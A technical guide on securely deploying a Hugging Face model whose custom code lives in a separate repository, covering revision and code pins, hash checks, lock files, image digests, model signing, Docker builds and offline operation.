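A Git commit contains the hash of a folder listing, and the listing contains the hash of every file and subfolder. If someone changes a file, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of the listing and the commit. For a large weights file, the listing covers the small pointer file, where two lines matter (the hash is shortened):

```
oid sha256:5be1f0…c47a
size 4932808448
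```

The first line gives the SHA-256 of the real file, which is how the commit hash reaches the weights. The engineer can check this link without relying on the program that downloaded them. With the weights in a folder called `a`, the engineer clones A without its large files, switches to the approved commit and compares the two sets of hashes:

```
GIT_LFS_SKIP_SMUDGE=1 git clone "$A_ADDRESS" pointers
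git -C pointers checkout 7c1e5d0b9a42f6837e0d1c5b8a93f2e4d6071b3c
grep "oid sha256" pointers/*.safetensors
sha256sum a/*.safetensors
```

Hashing 14 gigabytes takes about a minute. A mismatch could mean a damaged download, a file from another version or deliberate tampering, and in each case the engineer shouldn't use the file.

Git's 40-character hashes come from SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A similar attack on the engineer is unlikely, because B's publisher would have to prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash in advance, and Git now checks for the known technique. Recording a SHA-256 hash for each of B's Python files takes seconds and protects against such an attack.

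### Which setting applies to which repository

According to Hugging Face's documentation, `revision` in Transformers sets the version of the model, and `code_revision` sets the version of the code if it is in a different repository. Both default to "main". In the source code, an omitted `code_revision` takes the value of `revision`, but only when the code and the model are in the same repository. A model that keeps its code with its weights therefore needs only `revision`. In the example, the model is in A and the code is in B, so if the user leaves out `code_revision`, the library fetches the latest file from B's main branch.

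The library can't reuse A's hash for B, because B has no commit with that hash. It only logs its usual warning about new code files instead of stopping with an error. The warning ends with a suggestion to pin a revision, even though the user has already done so. If the current files are already in the cache, the library logs no warning.

Published examples make this mistake easy to copy. Hugging Face's guide to loading models recommends pinning custom models by commit hash as an extra layer of security, but its example sets only `revision`, which is enough when the repository holds its own code. Baseten's *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security* also sets only `revision` for `jina-embeddings-v2-base-en`, with a comment that the pin prevents malicious code execution. Jina AI keeps that model's code in a separate repository, so the pin covered everything except the code,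 unless the configuration was different at the older commit in Baseten's example.

Some developers also confuse pinning a model's version with allowing its code to run. The revision setting selects the version, and `trust_remote_code` controls whether the code may run, but Siddiq and colleagues found people who believed that setting one also took care of the other. Believing that a revision turns on `trust_remote_code` is mostly harmless, because the model fails to load. Believing that `trust_remote_code=True` also fixes the version is worse, because the developer will run whatever the publisher uploads next. The researchers sorted the discussions by hand with only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50), so their categories are rough, but this confusion is plausible.

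### Four ways to load the example model

```python
a = "7c1e5d0b9a42f6837e0d1c5b8a93f2e4d6071b3c"
b = "e28b4f719d3c06a5f1b7e84c2d905a63bf17c8d0"
load = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained

load("A", trust_remote_code=True)                                # unsafe
load("A", trust_remote_code=True, revision=a)                    # half-pinned
load("A", trust_remote_code=True, revision=a, code_revision=b)   # fully pinned
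load("./model", trust_remote_code=True, local_files_only=True)   # vendored
```

| Call | Weights and configuration | Python code | If B disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Latest | Latest | Fails on a new machine |
| Half-pinned | Fixed | Latest | Fails on a new machine |
| Fully pinned | Fixed | Fixed | Fails on a new machine |
| Vendored | Fixed by the folder | Fixed by the folder | Still loads |

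The half-pinned call fixes the weights and the configuration, so A's publisher can no longer redirect `auto_map` to a third repository. But whoever controls B can still replace the code that handles every prompt, and the change would not appear in A's history.

The fully pinned call closes that gap for A and B, but the tokenizer loads in a separate call that needs the same settings. Hugging Face's source also uses a single `code_revision` for both the configuration class and the model class. In a half-converted fine-tuned copy, those classes come from two repositories, so one hash can't be right for both and loading should fail. Loading the configuration first with `AutoConfig`, using its own hash, and passing the result to the model call as `config` avoids this. Adapters have a similar problem because the library replaces the adapter's name with the base model's but keeps the same `revision`.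 Loading the base model and the adapter separately is simpler.

A pin on B also doesn't cover anything that B's code downloads. At the approved commit, `attention_b.py` tries to fetch an attention kernel from another repository. Pinning the hash keeps the line that requests the kernel from changing, but the kernel's publisher can still change the kernel.

The vendored version avoids these problems. The engineer has already removed the kernel download, copied B's files into A's folder and deleted B's name from `auto_map`, which now reads:

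```json
"auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_b.BConfig",
    "AutoModel": "modeling_b.BModel",
    "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_b.BForCausalLM"
}
```

The call needs `trust_remote_code=True` even for a local folder. A colleague who searches the company's code for that setting will find this call along with the unsafe ones, so a comment beside it should explain where the model's code came from.

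A model loaded from a folder on disk uses whatever files the folder contains, and `revision` and `code_revision` have no effect. The engineer has edited `config.json`, so the folder no longer matches A's commit. The engineer therefore keeps the small files in the company's own Git repository, where a new commit hash identifies the edited set, and records the SHA-256 of each weights file.

When the library copies local code into the module cache, it names the subfolder after the first 16 characters of a SHA-256 hash of the code file and the neighbouring files it imports. The configuration file and the model file each get their own value. If the engineer notes both values at the first load, they can later tell from an error message whether the running service used the same code.

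### Pinning in vLLM

vLLM has three options for versions: `--revision` for the model, `--code-revision` for the code and `--tokenizer-revision` for the tokenizer. A server that downloads the example model from the hub would need all of them:

```
vllm serve A --trust-remote-code \
  --revision 7c1e5d0b9a42f6837e0d1c5b8a93f2e4d6071b3c \
  --code-revision e28b4f719d3c06a5f1b7e84c2d905a63bf17c8d0 \
  --tokenizer-revision 7c1e5d0b9a42f6837e0d1c5b8a93f2e4d6071b3c
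```

Before vLLM 0.22.0, this command could still load the wrong code. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* describes a flaw that let vLLM load some files from the default branch even when the operator had asked for a fixed version. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code, weights* contains the full advisory. When an `auto_map` entry led to another repository, vLLM passed on the model's revision and the trust setting but left out `code_revision`. The mistake was in the function that looks for Transformers classes. vLLM probably uses this function for a model like the example, since it has no implementation of the model's architecture.

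The flaw also affected models whose files were all in one repository. Kimi-Audio, a speech model from Moonshot AI, includes a copy of the speech recogniser Whisper in a subfolder. vLLM loaded the main weights at the requested version but took Whisper's configuration and weights from the default branch. It had similar bugs when loading the image processor for Kimi K2.5, some extra weights for the embedding model BGE-M3, and GGUF files that the operator requested directly.

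Because of this flaw, an operator who relies on pins needs a more recent version of vLLM than 0.18.0, the minimum for the earlier flaws. According to Corgea, the advisory doesn't claim that the flaw bypassed `trust_remote_code=False` or that anyone exploited it. An operator can check an existing server by looking in its module cache, where the subfolder for B should have the approved commit hash as its name. The vendored model doesn't depend on this fix, because its code, configuration and weights all come from one local folder.

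### Python packages

The packages around the model need pins too, since they run with the same access as B's code. Baseten recommends exact versions, such as `transformers==4.32.1`. That pin doesn't cover the packages Transformers depends on or identify the exact file to install. PyPI, Python's public package index, doesn't let publishers replace a file, but they can add another to an old release. A different index can also offer a different file with the same name and version.

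Attackers have exploited the second weakness. In December 2022, PyTorch's test builds depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch kept on its own index. An attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and pip, Python's standard installer, fetched the attacker's package instead. Pip would have stopped the installation if the user had recorded the real file's hash.

A lock file contains those hashes. It lists every package, including indirect dependencies, with an exact version and a SHA-256 for each file that the installer may use. A package often has several hashes because it has a separate file for each kind of processor or version of Python. These commands create a lock file from a short list of the packages the engineer wants, and then install from it:

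```
uv pip compile requirements.in --generate-hashes -o requirements.lock
pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.lock
```

With `--require-hashes`, pip refuses any file whose hash isn't in the lock file. With `--only-binary`, it also refuses source packages, which can run a build script during installation. The build may download further packages that the lock file doesn't cover.

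The engineer shouldn't build the list of packages from Transformers' error messages. The `pip install` command in those messages has no version number, so it installs the newest release. It also uses the name in the import line, which may not be the name of the package. For example, `cv2` comes from the `opencv-python` package. Someone who pastes the command could install an unrelated package that a stranger has registered under the import name.

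### The base image

Most people don't build an inference server's image from nothing. They start from a base image that already contains the operating-system libraries, Python and vLLM. The first line of the build instructions should identify it by digest:

```
FROM vllm/vllm-openai:v0.22.0@sha256:3c8f27…9be1
```

When an image reference includes both a tag and a digest, Docker uses the digest and ignores the tag, which is only for human readers. If the publisher moves the tag to a rebuilt image, the engineer still gets the old one, including its security flaws, which the section on patching covers.

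The digest covers every package in the base image, so the lock file needs to cover only what the engineer adds. For the example model, that might be just `einops`, if the image doesn't already have it. Installing a new package can cause pip to upgrade one already in the image, so the engineer should create the lock file against the image's existing versions.

The graphics card driver is installed on the server, not in the image, so the engineer can't pin it here. Its version is still worth recording because a different driver can change the model's outputs slightly.

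### Kernels and tokenizer data

A pinned package can still download something the first time it runs. Attention kernels from the hub are the riskiest of these downloads because they are programs, and GitLab notes that Transformers ran them without a sandbox. Even a kernel the user has permitted comes from a third repository, with its own publisher and main branch.

Doing without a separate kernel is easier than reading it, fixing its commit and keeping a copy, as the engineer did with B's code, because kernels usually include compiled files, which are much harder to review than Python. In Transformers, `attn_implementation="sdpa"` selects PyTorch's own attention function, which is part of a package that the engineer has already pinned. If that is too slow, the next best choice is a kernel that ships inside the base image, because the image's digest covers it.

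Tokenizer data is less dangerous but easy to miss. A's commit hash covers the tokenizer files and the chat template in A, but some tokenizers depend on a package that fetches its vocabulary separately. OpenAI's `tiktoken` package downloads a vocabulary file when a program first asks for it and saves it in a cache folder. That download would fail on the cluster. Elsewhere, a changed vocabulary could do more harm than an error, because the model would receive different token numbers for the same text and give poor answers even though its weights hadn't changed.

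The first load in the disconnected virtual machine should have exposed downloads like these, but only if the caches were empty. If a file is left over from an earlier experiment, the load can succeed even though the set of pins is incomplete.

### Keeping an internal mirror

A hash identifies a file but doesn't keep it available. If B's publisher deletes the repository, the fully pinned call fails, and the engineer can't rebuild the service. If the publisher renames it, the hub redirects requests until someone else takes the old name. A publisher can also squash a repository's history into a single commit to save space. The old hash may then stop working, even though the repository looks intact.

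An internal mirror protects builds by keeping a copy of everything they need inside the company. Baseten suggests a private repository on Hugging Face or a general file store such as Amazon's S3. The private repository survives deletion of the original, but an outage at Hugging Face would still stop a build. The company's own storage makes more sense for a service that has to run without Hugging Face. Ten versions of the example model's weights would take about 140 gigabytes, which costs little to store compared with a server that can run the model.

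If the engineer uploads B's files to a new Git repository, the new commit has a different hash even if every file is identical, because the hash also depends on the history, the author and the date. The SHA-256 of each file stays the same, so the engineer can compare those to check the copy.

Some companies use a caching proxy, which passes requests on to the hub and keeps a copy of each file it delivers. Transformers can use one if the `HF_ENDPOINT` environment variable is set to the proxy's address. A proxy saves time, but it doesn't replace pinning. A program that requests "main" may still get the publisher's latest version, and the proxy may delete old files to make room. It also has no copy of a file nobody has requested.

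The mirror should also hold the Python package files and the base image, since their publishers can delete them. Very few people should be able to write to it, and nobody should be able to overwrite an existing version. Otherwise, someone who steals any colleague's password could change the files, much as a stranger could upstream.

### What a signature adds

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, but not who made the file. If the engineer copies a hash from a page that an attacker controls, the attacker's file will match it. A digital signature connects files to a person or organisation. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

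The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature therefore covers the weights, the configuration, the chat template and any Python files in the folder. The result is a single file called `model.sig`, according to ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*.

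Like the half-pinned call, a signature on A wouldn't cover the code in B. It would protect the `auto_map` entry that names B, but B's publisher would have to sign the code separately.

OpenSSF lets signers use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore. Sigstore is an open-source service that ties a signature to an online account, so the signer doesn't have to guard a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that anyone verifying such a signature has to supply the expected identity and the login provider that confirms it. This check is needed because anyone can make a valid signature with their own account. The engineer needs to get the publisher's identity from somewhere other than the model's repository, such as the publisher's website.

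The signing tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025, and Maruseac (2025) announced the OMS specification that June. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added more signing methods and hash functions, but a bug made its Python interface fail with the default signing configuration. Sigstore's *Releases* lists the fix in 1.1.1.

Adoption is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, says Google's Kaggle hub is also adopting it. Someone who downloads from Hugging Face should look for a signature but may not find one, especially from a small publisher.

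Google (2025) describes the purpose of signing as letting users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. This helps if someone else re-registers a publisher's old account name, because the new owner can't sign as the original publisher. It helps less if an account is stolen, because with Sigstore, a thief who can log in as the publisher can also sign as the publisher. A publisher can also sign a model that they've put a credential stealer in. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the code is safe to run, so they can't replace the review.

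For the example service, the company's own signature may be the most useful. If A or B has a publisher's signature, the engineer checks it before editing, because changing `config.json` invalidates that signature. Once the reviewers have approved the edited folder, the security team signs it with a company key to vouch for these exact files. An ordinary key pair suits this better than Sigstore, since the build system and the cluster can check the signature offline with a stored public key. Maruseac recommends verifying a model when it arrives at a hub and again when someone selects it for deployment. Here, that means once on entry to the mirror and once before the build.

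ralphbean distinguishes signatures, which show who vouched for the files, from provenance, which records how someone built the model, and software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list what it contains. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif notes that the two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record which model another one came from but can't prove it cryptographically. An SBOM that lists A's commit is therefore only as reliable as the person or program that wrote it.

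### A sample pin manifest

The engineer now has a dozen or so identifiers. They belong in one file, which the build reads directly so that nobody has to retype a hash. The values below are invented, and the longer hashes are shortened:

```yaml
model: example-7b-chat
acceptance_record: 2026-12-04
weights:
  repository: A
  commit: 7c1e5d0b9a42f6837e0d1c5b8a93f2e4d6071b3c
  files:
    model-00001-of-00003.safetensors: sha256:5be1f0…c47a
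    model-00002-of-00003.safetensors: sha256:a90d33…18e2
    model-00003-of-00003.safetensors: sha256:77c6b4…f05d
code:
  repository: B
  commit: e28b4f719d3c06a5f1b7e84c2d905a63bf17c8d0
  changes: kernel download removed; auto_map uses local files
vendored_copy:
  repository: company Git, models/example-7b-chat
  commit: 41d7c09e5ab26f83d1940c7be5a8f2603d9b17e4
  file_list: files.sha256
  file_list_hash: sha256:0c94ae…6d31
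tokenizer_and_template: from A, same commit
kernels: only those in the base image
packages:
  lock_file: requirements.lock
  lock_file_hash: sha256:e1752b…90fc
base_image: vllm/vllm-openai@sha256:3c8f27…9be1
signature: model.sig, security team key 2026-02
tested_with_gpu_driver: 580.95.05
```

The manifest records the publishers' two commit hashes, which show where the files came from, and the company's, which identifies what the service will load. With all three, a colleague can download the originals, compare them with the vendored copy and confirm that the engineer made only the listed changes.

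The file list, `files.sha256`, contains a hash for everything in the finished model folder. The engineer creates it from inside that folder and saves it one level up, so that it doesn't include itself:

```
find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2 > ../files.sha256
```

The best way to check a copy is to run the same command there, save the result under another name and compare the two lists with `diff`. `sha256sum -c` checks only the files on the list, so it would report success even if somebody had added a file such as `custom_generate/generate.py`, which Transformers can run when `auto_map` doesn't list it.

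Any change to the manifest should go through the same approval as a change to the company's own code. For a new commit of B, that means comparing it with the old version and repeating the first load. A new hash for the same weights needs an explanation before anyone accepts it. The manifest can't yet include the digest of the finished image, which doesn't exist until the build has run.

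## Building the model into a container image

The pin manifest lists every part of the service, but the parts are still spread across a hub, a package index, a company Git repository and a base image. The engineer now combines them into one container image that can start without downloading anything.

### The build file

Docker, the most common tool for making images, follows instructions in a text file called a Dockerfile. This one has two stages. The first has network access and collects the model's files. The second becomes the finished image and copies only the files it needs from the first. The `vendored` folder holds A's small files and B's reviewed Python. The long hashes are shortened here.

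```dockerfile
# syntax=docker/dockerfile:1@sha256:b6af51…2e0d

# Stage 1: download and check the files, but never load the model
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:9d4f0a…77b1 AS fetch
COPY fetch.lock /tmp/
RUN pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r /tmp/fetch.lock
RUN --mount=type=secret,id=hf_token,env=HF_TOKEN \
    hf download A --revision 7c1e5d0b9a42f6837e0d1c5b8a93f2e4d6071b3c \
      --include "*.safetensors" --local-dir /weights \
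    && rm -rf /weights/.cache
COPY vendored/ /small/
COPY files.sha256 /tmp/
RUN for d in /weights /small; do \
      (cd $d && find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} +); done \
    | LC_ALL=C sort -k 2 | diff /tmp/files.sha256 -

# Stage 2: the finished image
FROM vllm/vllm-openai:v0.22.0@sha256:3c8f27…9be1
COPY requirements.lock /tmp/
RUN pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r /tmp/requirements.lock \
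    && useradd --uid 10001 --home-dir /scratch --create-home model
COPY --link --from=fetch /weights/ /model/
COPY --link --from=fetch /small/ /model/
ENV HOME=/scratch HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 \
    HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1 VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1
USER 10001
ENTRYPOINT ["vllm", "serve", "/model", "--trust-remote-code", \
            "--served-model-name", "example-7b-chat"]
```

The first line, though formatted like a comment, tells Docker which program to download to interpret the rest of the file. The tag `docker/dockerfile:1` can later point to a different version, so this program must also be pinned by digest.

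`hf` is Hugging Face's download tool. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* recommends installing it with a script from the web, and also suggests `uvx`, which always runs the latest version. A build should instead install the version pinned in a lock file. The `--include` filter leaves out any pickle files in A. The tool also creates a hidden `.cache` folder beside the weights for its own records. The build deletes this folder because it isn't on the file list.

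The last instruction in the first stage hashes every file and compares the result with `files.sha256`. A changed, missing or extra file stops the build. The engineer should also use `LC_ALL=C` when making the original list, because a laptop may otherwise sort the names in a different order. The tool's own check, `hf cache verify`, can detect a damaged download, but it isn't independent of the hub because it gets the checksums from there. It would also report a mismatch for the edited `config.json`.

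Docker can also download individual files with `ADD --checksum`, which fails if a file's SHA-256 doesn't match the expected value. This works well for a public model with a few large files, since the first stage then needs no download tool.

In the second stage, `useradd` creates an account without administrator rights, and `USER` makes the service run under it. `USER` identifies the account by number because Kubernetes can refuse containers that run as the administrator, but can't check this from a name. The files in `/model` still belong to the administrator, so B's code can read them but not change them.

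This command builds the image and sends it to the company's registry, the server that stores its images:

```
docker buildx build --secret id=hf_token,env=HF_TOKEN \
  --metadata-file build.json --push \
  -t company/example-7b-chat:2026-12-05 .
```

Docker writes the image digest to `build.json`, and the engineer copies it into the pin manifest.

### Downloading the files without loading the model

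Many people fill an image by loading the model once during the build, with a line such as `RUN python -c "..."` that calls `from_pretrained`. The library then finds and saves most of the files automatically. But with `trust_remote_code=True`, this also runs the publisher's code on a machine with network access and, if the model is private, an access token. The code could send the token elsewhere or change the Python packages in the image, in which case the image digest would identify the altered version.

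A workaround that christopherfox posted in the Hugging Face thread about the missing Nomic file has this problem. The script loads a Nomic model with custom code allowed and saves it to a folder. It then downloads the two missing Python files from the second repository and removes that repository's name from `config.json`. These last two steps are much the same as the engineer's, and the result works offline. But the code has already run when the model was loaded, and the script doesn't pin a version of either repository, so two builds on different days could contain different code.

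`hf` downloads Python files without running them. The first stage of the build file above doesn't have PyTorch or Transformers installed, so an accidental attempt to load the model there would fail. The model first runs in the finished image, after the token is gone.

Once the company's mirror has a copy of the weights, the build should download them from there. When a Nomic model stopped working in production, philipkiely-baseten tried reverting to an earlier version of the repository, but this failed because the old dependency no longer existed.

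### Keeping access tokens out of the image

Some publishers require users to log in before downloading a model, so the build needs a Hugging Face token. Several easy mistakes can leave the token in the image.

Docker's *Build secrets* warns against passing secrets as build arguments (`ARG`) or environment variables (`ENV`), because both persist in the final image. Anyone who has the image can read build arguments by running `docker history --no-trunc`, as *Don't leak your Docker image's build secrets* explains. The same article warns against copying a password file into the image and deleting it later, because deleting the file only hides it.

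A Hugging Face token can also end up in the image, because `hf auth login` saves it in `~/.cache/huggingface`, where downloaded models also go by default. Someone who logs in on a laptop, downloads A and copies that whole folder into the image will copy the token too.

The build file uses a secret mount, which makes the token available to one `RUN` instruction without saving it in a layer. The mount can't protect the token from a program that runs in that instruction, which is another reason not to load the model there. For a public model, the engineer can remove the mount.

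Docker also has a build check, *SecretsUsedInArgOrEnv*, that warns about `ARG` and `ENV` entries whose names suggest a secret. It would presumably catch `HF_TOKEN` but miss a token in a variable called `SETTING_2`. Using two stages limits the damage from such a mistake, because nothing from the first stage reaches the finished image unless it is copied, but a build cache that colleagues share may still contain the first stage. If a token does end up in an image, the engineer should revoke it. Deleting the image isn't enough, because someone may already have a copy.

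### Offline settings

`HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` makes Hugging Face's libraries use only local files. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* lists the accepted values as `1`, `ON`, `YES` and `TRUE`, in capitals or lower case. Any other value counts as off, so `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=enabled` has no effect and gives no warning.

Without this setting, the library checks the hub for newer versions of files it already has. It waits up to 10 seconds for each reply before using the local copy. If the cluster's firewall silently discards the requests, a model with a dozen files could take two minutes longer to start, and an engineer might blame the delay on the model's size.

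Hugging Face's *Installation* also describes `local_files_only=True`, which has the same effect as `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` but only for a single `from_pretrained` call. The environment variable is safer for a server, because vLLM makes several such calls that the engineer doesn't write. In the forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, a user had downloaded all of a model's files, but vLLM still failed to start without a connection, logging "Error retrieving file list" and "Connection reset by peer". Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` fixed this, and the user could still request the model by its hub name.

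The build file gives vLLM a plain folder, `/model`, because the download cache is easy to copy incorrectly. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* describes three folders for each cached repository. `blobs` holds the files, `snapshots` holds links to them arranged by commit, and `refs` records which commit a name such as "main" last referred to. Copying only `snapshots` produces broken links. A download by commit hash doesn't record "main" in `refs`, so a program that loads "A" without specifying a version may fail offline even though every file is there.

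The other two variables turn off usage statistics, which Hugging Face's libraries and vLLM otherwise collect. None of these settings restricts B's code.

### What still tries to download at start-up

A container image can include all of a model's weights and still need a network connection. In a GitHub issue, thoughtpolice (2024) described this problem in an image with a Nomic model built in. The developer had requested a fixed version and saved the model with the library's `save` function, but every new container downloaded the Python code again and ran it. Copying the Python files next to the weights didn't help, because the saved configuration still referred to the hub. The developer solved the problem by also editing `config.json`.

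The same problem came up with `jina-embeddings-v3`. In *Unable to load the model through sentence_transformerss*, adi751 got the model to load from disk by downloading both repositories and changing the configuration to use the local code. Tom Aarsen, who maintains the Sentence Transformers library, replied that there was no other way to make such a model work fully offline.

These are the errors an engineer is most likely to see:

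| What is missing | Typical error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, requested by its hub name | "couldn't find it in the cached files" or `LocalEntryNotFoundError` | Use the folder `/model` |
| A valid configuration in the folder | "Invalid repository ID or local directory specified" | Check the path and `config.json` |
| Code in B | "Could not locate the `configuration_b.py` inside B" | Copy the code and remove B's name from `auto_map` |
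| A file that B's code imports | `ModuleNotFoundError` with a name that begins `transformers_modules` | Copy every file on the review list |
| A Python package | "This modeling file requires the following packages" | Add it to the lock file |
| An attention kernel from the hub | Usually `LocalEntryNotFoundError` or `OfflineModeIsEnabled` | Use `sdpa` or a kernel in the base image |
| A tokenizer vocabulary | A connection error from `tiktoken` | Put the file in the image |
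| Tools for compiling GPU code | "Failed to find C compiler" or a missing `Python.h` | Add a compiler and the Python headers |

An imported file can be missing even when the machine is online. In adi751's case, loading stopped because the library couldn't find a file called `block.py`. A Jina AI developer thought the library had fetched only the files that the main model file imported directly, and added more imports to that file as a fix. Copying all the reviewed files avoids this.

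Forum advice can make things worse. In *HuggingFace offline error*, a user with a local model got the first error in the table. One reply suggested setting `trust_remote_code=True`, letting the library use non-local files, and sending requests to an unofficial mirror of the hub. That might well fix the error, but it would do so by downloading files from a third party and allowing them to run.

Vocabulary files are a common problem with OpenAI's gpt-oss models. vLLM suggests downloading the files in advance and setting `TIKTOKEN_ENCODINGS_BASE` to their folder. *Issue with run gpt-oss-120b in vLLM* includes commands for the two files, `cl100k_base.tiktoken` and `o200k_base.tiktoken`. Other programs that use `tiktoken` need `TIKTOKEN_CACHE_DIR` instead. According to *Letta Desktop requiring (and reaching out to) internet access?*, that folder must store each file under the SHA-1 hash of its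 web address, not its ordinary name. Either way, the engineer should add each file's SHA-256 to the manifest.

vLLM and PyTorch generate small GPU programs and compile them when the server starts. This often involves no download, but it requires a compiler and Python's header files. Official vLLM images normally include these, but someone who builds a smaller image may remove them. Some GPU libraries also download ready-made kernels for particular cards, so the engineer should test the image on the same type of card that the cluster uses. Adding `--enforce-eager` to the vLLM command skips most of the compilation but makes responses slower.

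The quickest way to find whatever is still missing is to start the image without a network:

```
docker run --rm --gpus all --network none --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:exec --tmpfs /scratch:exec \
  company/example-7b-chat:2026-12-05
```

The engineer then sends a few prompts from inside the container with `docker exec`, since some downloads happen only on the first request.

### The module cache on a read-only file system

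The `--read-only` option prevents programs in the container from changing the image's files while they run. It's a good setting for the cluster too, because it stops B's code from altering or adding to the Python packages. But Transformers still needs a writable directory, because it copies custom code to its module cache before importing it, even if the code is already in `/model`.

If the cache folder is on a read-only file system, loading stops with `[Errno 30] Read-only file system`. `[Errno 13] Permission denied` means the folder is writable, but not by this user. This often happens when a container runs under an account with no home folder. In the forum thread *PermissionError*, the program tried to write to `/.cache`, and the suggested fix was to set `HF_HOME` to a folder the user could write to.

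The build file avoids both errors by setting the home folder to `/scratch`. By default, Transformers, vLLM and the GPU compilers put most of their temporary files under the home folder. On the cluster, `/scratch` should be an empty temporary volume that is used by only one container and deleted with it. Sharing it between containers would save some compilation time, but one compromised container could then change the code that others run. The test command needs the `exec` option because Docker otherwise stops compiled programs from running in temporary folders.

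A read-only download cache can cause a less visible problem on machines with a connection. *Fix cached_files silently returning stale file on read-only filesystem (EROFS)* (ydshieh, August 2026) describes how Transformers would find a newer version on the hub, fail to save it and then use the old file without an error. Someone who had updated a model to fix a security problem could have kept using the old one. The example service isn't affected, since it loads from a folder and never asks for a newer version.

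### Size and transfer time

The example model's weights take up 14 gigabytes, or 112 gigabits. A node (one server in the cluster) needs about 112 seconds to download them at 1 gigabit per second. Fifty nodes download 700 gigabytes in total.

The nodes can all finish in 112 seconds only if the registry can send 50 gigabits per second. With a 10-gigabit connection, each node gets 0.2 gigabits per second, and the download takes 560 seconds, or more than nine minutes. If the base image is 10 gigabytes, each node has to download 24 gigabytes the first time, which takes 16 minutes for all 50.

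The node also has to unpack the layers. Compression makes weights only a little smaller, so on a fast network it can add more time than it saves. Many nodes keep both the compressed layers and the unpacked files, so the engineer should allow disk space for roughly twice the image's size.

If the engineer copied the weights and then changed their owner in a separate step with `chown -R 10001 /model`, Docker would store all 14 gigabytes a second time, because each layer holds a complete copy of every file it changes. The service only needs to read the weights, so their owner doesn't matter.

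### Sending a patch without resending the weights

A node downloads only the layers it doesn't already have. The build file therefore puts the weights and the small files in separate layers, even though both end up in `/model`. If a single `COPY` instruction copied both, every node would have to download 14 gigabytes after a typo was corrected in the chat template.

With the `--link` option, Docker creates each of these layers independently of the ones below it. When the base image changes, Docker can therefore place the existing weights layer on top of the new base instead of having to rebuild the weights layer too.

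Assuming a 10-gigabyte base image and 10 megabytes of small files, these are the approximate downloads for each kind of change:

| Change | Each node | 50 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| B's code, chat template or tokenizer | 10 MB | 0.5 GB |
| One small Python package | 1 MB | 0.05 GB |
| Base image | Up to 10 GB | Up to 500 GB |
| Weights | 14 GB | 700 GB |

A fix to B's code takes less than a tenth of a second to download at 1 gigabit per second, although vLLM still has to restart and load the weights from disk. A new node has none of the layers yet, so it has to download the whole image.

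The saving depends on the layer of weights keeping the same hash. A layer also records each file's modification date, so if a fresh build machine downloads the same weights again, the new dates can change the hash. The nodes will then download all 14 gigabytes again. Keeping the build cache usually prevents this. Docker's build engine can also set the dates to a fixed value, using the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` variable and the `rewrite-timestamp=true` output option. Before releasing a small patch, the engineer can check that the layer of weights has the same hash in the old and new manifests.

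Splitting the weights into three layers, one for each file, means an interrupted download loses less progress. It can also help with some registries, which don't accept a single 14-gigabyte layer.

### Alternatives to baking

Baking is not the only way to get a model onto an isolated cluster. Kubernetes can now mount one image as a folder inside a container that runs another. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), the design document for this feature, gives model weights as one of its main uses. The feature became stable in version 1.36, which Kubernetes (2026) announced in April. A company could therefore have one image for vLLM and another for the model:

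```yaml
spec:
  containers:
  - name: chat
    image: company/chat-server@sha256:c02f9a…41d8
    volumeMounts:
    - name: model
      mountPath: /model
  volumes:
  - name: model
    image:
      reference: company/example-7b-model@sha256:f81b36…a95c
      pullPolicy: IfNotPresent
```

The mounted folder is read-only, and Kubernetes downloads its contents from the registry with the same credentials as any other image. Kubernetes' *KEP-5365* notes that users can request the image by tag or, as here, by digest. Each node's container software must also support the feature, or the service won't start.

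According to the design document, the automatic rules some companies use to allow only approved images may cover the container's own image but not mounted ones. The engineer should test such a rule by trying to mount an unapproved model image. The risk is greater here than with weights alone, because the model folder also contains B's Python code.

An older method is to keep the model on one file server, which every container reads through a read-only network volume. An internal object store is similar, except that each new container first copies the weights to its own disk. Hugging Face's *Using pre-downloaded model weights* lists the disadvantages of downloading from the hub at every start: more network traffic, slower starts and possible rate limits. An internal store avoids the hub's rate limits, but each new container still has to transfer 14 gigabytes.

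| Method | Start-up | Storage | Audit | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baked into the image | At least 112 seconds for the weights on a new node, then from local disk | One copy in the registry and one or two on each node | One digest covers everything | Only changed layers |
| Mounted model image | About the same | About the same | Two digests | vLLM and the model change separately |
| Read-only network volume | Reads 14 GB over the network at every start | One copy | Needs its own hash check | Replace the folder and restart |
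| Internal object store | Copies 14 GB for every new container | One copy, plus one for each running container | Needs its own hash check | Upload the files and restart |

The volume and the store are the hardest to audit, because the digest of the vLLM image doesn't cover the model. Anyone who can write to the shared copy can change what all 50 nodes load. The engineer could compare the files with `files.sha256` at every start, but this adds about a minute. Both methods also need an exception in the network rules. With an object store, a separate container can download the model before vLLM starts, so B's code never has the store's password.

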